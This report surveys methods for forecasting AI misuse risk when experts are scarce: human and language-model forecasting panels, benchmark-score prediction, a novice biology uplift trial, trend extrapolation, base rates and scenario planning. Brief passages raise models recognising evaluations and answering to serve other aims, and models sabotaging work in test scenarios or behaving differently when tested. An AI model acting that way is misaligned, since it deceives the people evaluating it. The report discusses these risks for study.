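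In future studies, organisers could make conditional forecasts easier to correct by asking experts about each step separately. Experts would first estimate how many of 100 beginners could make a virus with help from a model that had passed the test, and then how likely an epidemic would be if that many could. If a laboratory trial later measured the first number, the organisers could replace the first estimate with the trial's result and keep the second.

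## Generalist forecasters and language models in place of scarce experts

An organiser who can't find enough domain experts, and has no suitable earlier forecasts to reuse, can ask generalist forecasters or language models instead. Generalists are easier to recruit, and a panel of language models costs a few dollars and answers in minutes. Both have done well on questions about politics and economics, but it is less clear that they would do well on questions such as how much an AI model would help a criminal write malware.

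### Forecasters against intelligence analysts

The best-known evidence for generalists is the claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. It comes from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers, while analysts answered the same questions on an internal prediction market. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.

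In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Yagudin and Arb (2022) reviewed every comparison they could find and concluded that part of the 30% came from the formula for combining forecasts. The project's best formula gave more weight to volunteers with good track records, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. This push makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several people each reach 70% for different reasons, their combined reasons justify more than 70%. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%.

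The analysts' market made no such adjustments. When the volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a later article by the same reviewers, puts the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

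The study also didn't test superforecasters separately, as Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed. Readers of the review pointed out that the winning formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. The analysts may also not have been experts on what they were forecasting. One reader noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been predicting the price of the rouble.

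An organiser with a few domain experts should therefore try a better formula for combining their forecasts before looking for different people. However, choosing how much weight to give each expert and how far to push the average towards 0% or 100% requires resolved questions, and there are few of those for AI risk.

### Disease forecasts

Yagudin and Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. The Institute for Progress describes what seems to be the same project, which covered 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues. If so, the 3% understates the forecasters' advantage over typical experts.

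Evidence from other cases is mixed. Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. But they didn't put the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine above 50% until mid-February 2022, while US intelligence had already described the risk as notable in early December 2021. The intelligence services presumably had information that the public lacked, as an AI developer's staff do before a model's release.

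In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The evidence suggests that good generalists and typical experts differ little in accuracy on questions that both groups understand. Generalists are easier to compare with one another, because many have public track records and most experts don't. The Institute for Progress points out that an organiser may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. Forecasters can then be worth consulting even where the best expert predicts better than the average forecaster.

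### Technical questions

The same article makes an exception for very technical subjects, where people without deep knowledge probably won't understand the question. Yagudin and Arb suspect that machine learning is one of these subjects, though they give this only a 40% probability. They suggest looking for machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting.

A generalist can estimate the chance that a criminal group without AI installs working malware on a company's network, as forecasters did for the baseline in SaferAI's Cybench pilot. But no historical rate shows how far that chance would rise if the group had a model that could solve a particular hacking puzzle. To estimate that, the forecaster would have to understand the puzzle, the malware and what the two have in common. Even the pilot's specialists disagreed about what they have in common.

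In the biorisk study, the generalists' estimates were close to the biologists', which is mildly encouraging. But both groups may have been wrong in the same way, and nobody has scored their answers. A better test would be for both groups to forecast the results of an uplift trial before they are published.

### Forecasters who work from experts' reasons

An organiser can also have specialists explain the problem and forecasters supply the estimates. For each step of an attack, two or three specialists write down what usually makes it fail, what evidence they have and which difficulties a model could remove. They leave out their own estimates, because the forecasters would tend to stay close to those figures. The forecasters read these notes, ask questions and give private estimates with reasons. The specialists then correct any factual mistakes in those reasons, and the forecasters estimate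 again.

The mixed design would save specialists a lot of time. In SaferAI's ransomware study, each expert gave 50 sets of answers and then revised them. In the mixed design, a specialist would instead write ten notes, one for each part of the attack. SaferAI did nearly the reverse, with superforecasters leading the discussion and cybersecurity experts giving the estimates.

The mixed design has some indirect support. The Institute for Progress observes that great forecasters often use experts' statements as inputs, and that mixing sources often helps. But the people who did best in the disease project had both forecasting skill and subject expertise themselves, and a forecaster who reads a virologist's notes may miss what the virologist knows from practice but didn't think to write down.

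The forecasters would also share any mistake in the notes. If eight forecasters read the same notes and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would provide about as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters. Giving each forecaster a different specialist's notes in the first round would help, provided the specialists relied on different evidence.

### How Scalable Delphi works

In a language-model panel, several runs of language models answer in different expert roles. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give the most detailed account of such a panel in *Scalable Delphi*. The organiser writes a briefing that defines the quantity to be estimated and sets out the evidence and assumptions, and software carries out the remaining steps.

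For questions about cyberattacks, the software runs the same model five times, instructing it to take a different role each time. The roles are a defensive security specialist with ten years' experience, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each run produces an estimate, a plausible range and an explanation, without access to the other answers.

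Another run acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower figures, and the points of agreement, without attributing a view to any role or recommending a number. The five panellists read the summary and answer again. The software then takes the mean of the final estimates, or the median if the quantity is skewed. If the panellists give full distributions, the software averages them with equal weights.

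Running SaferAI's Cybench pilot this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69. The much longer ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1, or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. An organiser can therefore repeat the exercise whenever the evidence changes, which is rarely possible with people.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody can check a panel's estimate of a criminal's chance of success, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on published benchmark results. They hid the score of one AI agent (a model plus the software that lets it act) and asked the panel to estimate that score from the other agents' scores. They used results from Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which is a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities.

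For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, estimates correlated with true scores at between 0.91 and 0.98. On BountyBench, part of this correlation came from differences between types of task. Most agents succeeded far more often at repairing flaws than at finding them, and simply predicting the average for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. The table therefore uses correlations within each type of task. Errors are in percentage points.

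| Benchmark | Correlation, all names withheld | Correlation, all names given | Average error of the two models' panels | Average error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

The correlations fell sharply when Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. The negative figures are not as bad as they look, because a panel with no other information tends to guess near the average of the scores it can see. Hiding a high score lowers that average, so the panel's guesses tend to be lowest when the true score is highest.

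The collapse shows that the panel used the information it received. But most of the improvement came from giving it the agents' names, and describing the benchmark alone barely helped. The task mainly required knowing which AI models are stronger, which is very different from knowing what criminals would do with them.

Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to recall Cybench scores without any other data, the errors were 13 to 19 points, about three or four times as large as the panel's. The descriptions may have helped a little, however, since the one for Claude 4 Opus mentioned its "higher success rate" on tasks like Cybench's.

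The test also had the panellists answer only once, so it provides no evidence that the mediator or the second round makes estimates more accurate. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see. This case matters most because risk estimates often concern models stronger than any that exist.

The panellists' ranges were much less reliable than their central estimates. The ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals, and someone who put them into a risk model would probably understate the uncertainty.

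### Comparison with three human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with language models. In the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried group of experts by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still, and differed from the worried group's by 12.8 points. The models' estimates were therefore closer to those of the experts who thought that skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks. That doesn't settle the disagreement, because the models' estimates were based on no more evidence about this than the experts' were.

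In the ransomware study, the models' probability estimates were close to the human medians, but some of their quantity estimates were not. The table gives the medians for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

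Multiplying the medians gives 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, about 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and about 158,000 for Opus 4.1. Both models' written reasons included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a shortage of targets, so those reasons don't explain why the Opus 4.1 estimate was so much higher.

Another large gap had a simpler cause, which was that the human experts and most of the models' panellists interpreted the question differently. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment among them is $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount paid by those who pay. In each model's panel, four of the five panellists started from the average over all victims, which is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's median came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

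The second round had made this mistake worse for Opus 4.1. The one panellist that had read the question as intended cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was far above the others. A human facilitator would ideally have asked that panellist how it had understood the question. Opus 4.1's written reasons didn't mention the $165,000 either. The figure appeared only in the working the model produced before answering, so an organiser who read only the written reasons could have missed the problem.

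In the third study, climate scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, their median was 120 millimetres, while both models' medians were about 65, even though the models' training data may have included the study. For 2300 under strong warming, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Overall, agreement was good close to a known starting point and poor further away. A human panel has the most to add in those distant cases, although it also has the least evidence there.

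### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI had already tried language models because it needed thousands of estimates for nine attack scenarios, and its human panel had covered only one of the scenarios. Murray and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert roles. In each role, the model broke the benchmark task into steps before estimating its effect on the attack. They used a single round because a second round had made little difference to the quality of the estimates in early trials.

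On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because a risk model multiplies the estimates together. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human figures, their total would be one-eighth of the human total. In some comparisons, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'.

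The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, and some of their answers were inconsistent in a way that a coherence check would catch. For some parts of the attack, they expected a model that could solve a harder task to help less than one that could solve only easier tasks, even though their instructions said that the first model could solve all the easier tasks too.

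Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk. Raising every quantity that a model gives wouldn't correct for this in all models. Opus 4.1 gave much higher quantities than the same human panel on the same scenario, so its quantities would have to be lowered. An organiser can't know which way a new model errs without a human panel to compare it with, and even that comparison assumes that the humans are right.

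One cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values. This check would catch a wildly wrong figure, but it might miss a plausible one that is three times too low, especially if the reviewer saw the model's number before forming a view.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

Language models have a better record on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. Epoch AI describes the questions as either market questions, which come from prediction sites, or dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

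The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems had probably done so. The leading system, Cassi AI's, combines several models and searches for recent news. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%, so the evidence that they match superforecasters is weaker.

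Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison is between new models and old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the statistical adjustment it relies on becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

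Another problem is that entrants can see the market's own probability on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This doesn't show that people are better than models. An entrant can score well on these questions by copying the price, but a panel on AI uplift would have no market price to copy.

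In Metaculus's own comparisons, its professional forecasters beat the best bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the difference in one quarter was not quite statistically significant, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, Metaculus said that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

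*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Still, the best systems are now at least close to the best people on this kind of question, which was not true a year earlier.

### Whether these questions resemble risk questions

A tournament question has a date and an answer, and news about it often appears every week. A risk model instead needs estimates of quantities such as the share of attacks that would succeed if criminals had a certain AI model. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a single attack can't show whether an estimate of such a rate was right. The rate also depends on assumptions that the organiser can change at will. Jackson and colleagues add that ForecastBench has not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

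There is little direct evidence on how well language models answer conditional questions, and it is discouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts think models are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expect gradual improvement. They are now running tests on a strategy game, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

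AI progress is hard for both models and people to forecast. Good forecasters usually start from a historical rate and adjust it a little, and on AI this has repeatedly produced forecasts that were too low. Asking a model to adopt the view of people who expect fast progress doesn't solve the problem. The institute's experts say the model then raises all its AI estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

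A risk model can partly avoid this difficulty if its questions specify the level of AI ability. A panel told to assume that an AI model can solve a five-hour puzzle doesn't have to predict when that will happen. But the panel still has to judge how such a model would affect the world, and tournament results provide little evidence about that.

### Shared errors and circular judgements

One model playing five roles is not equivalent to five experts, because changing the role affects the estimates less than changing the model does. In the repeat of the ransomware study, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the mediator's summary, the differences were 0.5 points between roles and 4.4 points between models. In the Cybench pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters"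 changed the estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

If the errors of five roles had a correlation of 0.9, the effective panel size would be 1.1, and a hundred roles would hardly raise it. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models, not by the final spread within one panel. Using models from several developers is only a partial remedy, because the models were probably trained on many of the same reports and could all repeat a mistake common in published work. Human experts have this problem too, but some also have experience that nobody has published.

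A more unusual objection is that the models would be judging systems like themselves, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. In SaferAI's study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates, and its own Cybench score helped define the current level of AI ability in the risk models. If a model's training had led it to underrate what such systems can do, the same bias would affect every estimate.

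Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in an evaluation and give answers that serve some other aim. They don't think this rules the method out, given how scarce experts are, but they want human oversight and checks against outside data. An organiser could also see whether the estimates change with an older model or one from another developer. That would help detect a bias peculiar to one model, but not a bias that all the models share.

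### Agreement, accuracy and acceptance

Language models and human experts can agree and both be wrong. Models learn from what experts write, so they could reproduce a profession's mistakes and appear to confirm them. Lorenz and Fritz accept this and treat agreement only as supporting evidence. They argue that a reliable method must at least predict the quantities that can be checked and respond sensibly to new evidence, so a method that fails either test should be rejected. This is a reasonable way to eliminate bad methods, but passing both tests doesn't show that the estimates nobody can check are accurate.

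Seed questions closer to the real problem would make the tests more demanding. Organisers could ask a language-model panel to predict the results of unpublished uplift trials, just as they might ask human experts. The panel could answer hundreds of such questions, so the number of trials would be the limit.

Even an accurate panel might not persuade the people who have to act on its estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that human experts have an institutional legitimacy that automated systems may lack. An official who restricts a product may have to defend the decision in court or before a legislature, where a specialist can answer questions and take responsibility for an estimate. Generalist forecasters may face a milder version of this problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a senior British adviser found explanations of how the disease was spreading more useful than forecasts, according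 to the superforecaster Michael Story, whom the Institute for Progress quotes.

Jackson and colleagues suggest combining models with human oversight. An organiser could run the language-model panel first, to find ambiguous wording and see where different models disagree. The human experts could spend their time on those questions and on numerical estimates, where the models have been least consistent. They should also answer a random sample of the remaining questions before seeing the models' estimates. If the organiser publishes both sets of answers, officials can see how far they differ before deciding how much to rely on the models' answers to the questions the experts didn't answer.

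## Methods that need neither experts nor earlier forecasts

Generalists and language models still supply judgements, but an organiser can sometimes use evidence instead. J. Scott Armstrong, who doubted that deep knowledge of a subject improves forecasts, wrote a guide to choosing a method, *Selecting Forecasting Methods* (2001). His first step is to check whether enough objective data exist. If they do, he recommends a quantitative method, because such methods had been more accurate than judgement in earlier comparisons. When forecasters expect large changes, he recommends modelling the causes instead of extending a trend. He also prefers simple methods to complex ones, and advises combining several when it is hard to choose.

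This guide fits AI badly. Test scores are plentiful, but records of AI-assisted attacks are scarce and records of AI catastrophes don't exist. Large changes are likely, and nobody has a reliable model of what causes them. An organiser can still start with a direct trial, which needs the most evidence, and move to less demanding methods if a trial isn't possible. Experts are still needed to some extent, because somebody has to decide what to measure, which past cases to count or which scenarios to consider.

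### A laboratory trial with beginners

The most direct way to find out how much AI models help beginners is to give the models to some beginners and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 76, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

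The participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence had three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Four of the participants with AI models (5.2% of that group) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that this result is hard to interpret. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Some other results favoured the models. In the cell task, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22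 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished. It is weaker evidence than their original comparison because it was not planned in advance.

Hong and colleagues used expert judgement and their own pilot tests to decide how many people to recruit for the trial. They assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, but both the experts and the pilot tests had made the work look easier than it was. At the real success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% would require roughly 350 people in each group.

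Hong and colleagues also had to decide what counted as success. After the trial, but before they knew who had used the models, they lowered the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because of experimental constraints.

### Forecasts of the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. These predictions can be checked against a measurement, which is rare for judgements about uplift.

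| Median forecast of success on the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most respondents overestimated how many beginners would succeed, with or without models, and the virologists were furthest off. The groups are small, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups stayed in the same order more than three-quarters of the time.

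The virologists' largest mistake was to greatly overrate what beginners can do without AI, perhaps because they were used to beginners who have a supervisor and a written method. They may have judged the models' help as well as anyone. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues put the increase for the core sequence at about a third, though with a range wide enough to include both. A forecaster may misjudge the baseline without misjudging the increase, which is another reason to ask for the two separately.

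Respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

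This change is small for such a surprising result, but it may be reasonable. Suppose someone had attributed a third of the 0.3% to beginners using AI, and the rest to trained scientists and laboratory accidents. Even if the trial had convinced her that beginners posed no danger, her estimate would have fallen only to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found more uplift. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. But respondents predicted that only 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

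### What the trial could not show

Those predictions may be too low, because some of the failures came from bad advice that newer models might not give. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right pieces and a way of joining them before any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right pieces, but only 12 people finished the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

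The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than the apparent 21% (12 of 56). Some of those who chose wrongly would probably have failed in the laboratory anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial could show more uplift.

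The result also depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Some had models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, and others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, which suggests that the beginners weren't making full use of them. A developer who had only this study would worry much more than one who had only the laboratory trial. It takes expertise to decide which study is closer to what an attacker has to do.

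Both studies provide little evidence about people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that such people may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial also gave participants a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks, so its 5.2% figure is not the chance that a beginner could make a dangerous virus at home.

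Trials are also slow. One of the trial's co-authors reports in a post for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, therefore treats the result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This plan only makes sense if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

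A developer can run a smaller trial before release, but it provides less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Assessors checked the plans for 14 elements a workable plan should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and the result wasn't statistically significant, but Reflection used it as one input to its assessment of Beam's added risk. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps, since a tie could mean that both are harmless or both are dangerous.

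### Extending a trend

When nobody can run a trial in time, a forecaster may still be able to extrapolate from past measurements. This requires several comparable measurements and an assumption about how growth will continue, and it gives an estimate of the future value of whatever was measured. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even the median forecast failed to beat an algorithm that extrapolated this way.

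For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's 50% time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) was about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be:

12 hours × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, roughly the average since 2019, it will be about 39 hours after a year, or one working week. If it doubles every four months, which fits the more recent data, it will be 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. After two years, the forecasts are about 129 hours and 768 hours. The longer record includes more models, but the recent one may better reflect how companies now train them. Forecasters can't tell from the data which period is the better guide, so they have to use their judgement.

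Armstrong advises modelling causes when large changes are likely. A forecaster who knows that spending on computing power is about to slow, or that models are starting to do much of the research, has a reason to depart from the trend. But she then needs to ask experts how strongly progress depends on each of these factors.

A test can also become too easy to measure a model precisely. METR gives a model tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve reaches 50%. To find that point, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview it reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. With the same tasks, METR couldn't confirm a forecast of 39 hours or one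 of 96 hours, or distinguish between them.

Adding longer tasks would raise the limit on what METR can measure, but it would be expensive. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take about 96 hours would require about 14,400 hours of skilled work. METR could ask specialists to estimate the times instead, but the measurement would then partly depend on their judgement.

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would only cover software tasks, so the inference gap would remain.

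### Base rates and the rule of three

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Calculating it requires only a count, not a trend. For example, if 25 of 100 recorded attempts to break into companies succeeded, 25% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next attempt.

It is hard to decide which cases are comparable. Perhaps only ten of those attempts were against companies of the right size, and four of the ten succeeded. This narrower class gives a rate of 40% from more relevant cases, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A forecaster can average the rates from the two classes or choose one, and either option requires a judgement about what matters in a break-in.

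For many AI risks the count is zero. This doesn't mean that the risk is zero, but it does limit how high it could plausibly be. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a developer tests a model 100 times in a simulated office and it never tries to sabotage the work, the upper bound is about 3%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 trials without an incident. That might still be too few for a model that people use a million times a day, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 incidents daily.

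The same reasoning works when the count is small but not zero. In the laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence. If the true success rate were 11.5%, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes about 5% of the time. The trial therefore gives an upper bound of about 11.5% for people like its participants, using the same models under the same conditions. Using that bound as the expected value in a risk model would overstate the trial's result.

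The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real situation. Suppose the developer's 100 tests were ten scenarios run ten times each, and the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario. The developer would have only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26%. We would also learn little from the bound if the model could recognise a test and behave differently in real use.

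The reference class matters even more for catastrophes. If we treat each year since the release of ChatGPT as a trial, we have about four years without an AI catastrophe, and the upper bound on the yearly risk is 53%. Counting from the first electronic computers gives about 80 years and a bound of 4%. This lower bound is less reassuring than it looks, because for most of those 80 years computers couldn't have caused such a catastrophe.

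### Showing that a model can't do it

Sometimes an organiser doesn't need a frequency, because the model can't do something that the harm requires. If a beginner could only make a virus with good troubleshooting advice, and the model can't give such advice, then it can't help the beginner succeed. AI developers call this an inability argument. In terms of probability, if step *S* is necessary for harm *H*:

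*P*(*H*) ≤ *P*(*S*)

The developer needs a step that every route to the harm includes, and a test that is easier than doing that step in reality. The test result is then an upper bound on how well the model would do the real step. If the model fails the test even when skilled people try to elicit its best performance, nobody has to estimate how many attackers there are or what they would do.

For several years, developers could use this argument for biological weapons because models did worse than experts on biology tests. The METR post points out that the argument no longer works, because models now outperform experts on most of these tests, as o3 did in virology. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautionary safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific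 background develop biological weapons.

Once a model passes the test, the test no longer provides an upper bound, but the model may still fail at another necessary step. After the laboratory trial, one could argue that beginners lack the manual skill to follow even good advice.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on this barrier. They argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills, which someone who has taken a university laboratory course may already have. The notebook study supports their warning, since some of the apparent clumsiness was a wrong choice made earlier.

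Inability arguments therefore depend on experts to claim that a step is necessary, and a single alternative route would make that claim false. Before relying on such an argument, a developer could pay a few specialists to look for a way around the step. This takes less time than asking a panel for probabilities, and a specialist who finds a route can describe it for others to check.

### Deciding without a probability

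An organisation may still have to act even if none of these methods gives a usable number. Under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the probabilities or how to work them out, planners often use scenario analysis. They describe several possible futures and look for a plan that would do acceptably well in all of them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and revised by researchers, recommends this approach for AI. It points out that defence planners prepare for conflicts without first agreeing on how probable they are. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation.

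One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given scenario than the best plan for that scenario. Suppose a developer is deciding what to do about a model that might help criminals. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars, including the cost of any harm.

| Plan | The model gives little help | It gives serious help, and the warning comes in time | It gives serious help, and the warning comes too late |
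|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Build safeguards, and switch them on after a warning | 20 | 100 | 1,020 |
| Use safeguards from the start | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the developer considers only the first two scenarios, building safeguards but waiting to use them looks best. That plan's largest regret is $40 million, compared with $60 million for using safeguards from the start and $940 million for having none. Adding the scenario with a late warning raises the waiting plan's largest regret to $960 million, so using safeguards from the start becomes the best plan.

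The decision depends on whether a late warning is plausible enough to include, which is a judgement of likelihood even though nobody has stated a probability. If the only possibilities are that the model gives little help or that the warning comes too late, waiting leads to smaller losses on average only when the chance of a late warning is below about 4%. A developer who leaves that scenario out is acting as if the chance were lower than this.

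Touzet and colleagues make the related objection that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. A planner with twenty plausible scenarios and enough money to prepare for five will probably favour the ones that seem more likely. Rough categories can help. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places threats on a grid by likelihood and impact, though the people who fill in the grid still have to estimate likelihood.

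A precautionary trigger is a rule for what an organisation will do if it observes a particular result. RAND's report suggests reassessing plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The METR post adds that safeguards take months to build, so a developer has to decide separately when to start building them and when to have them working reliably.

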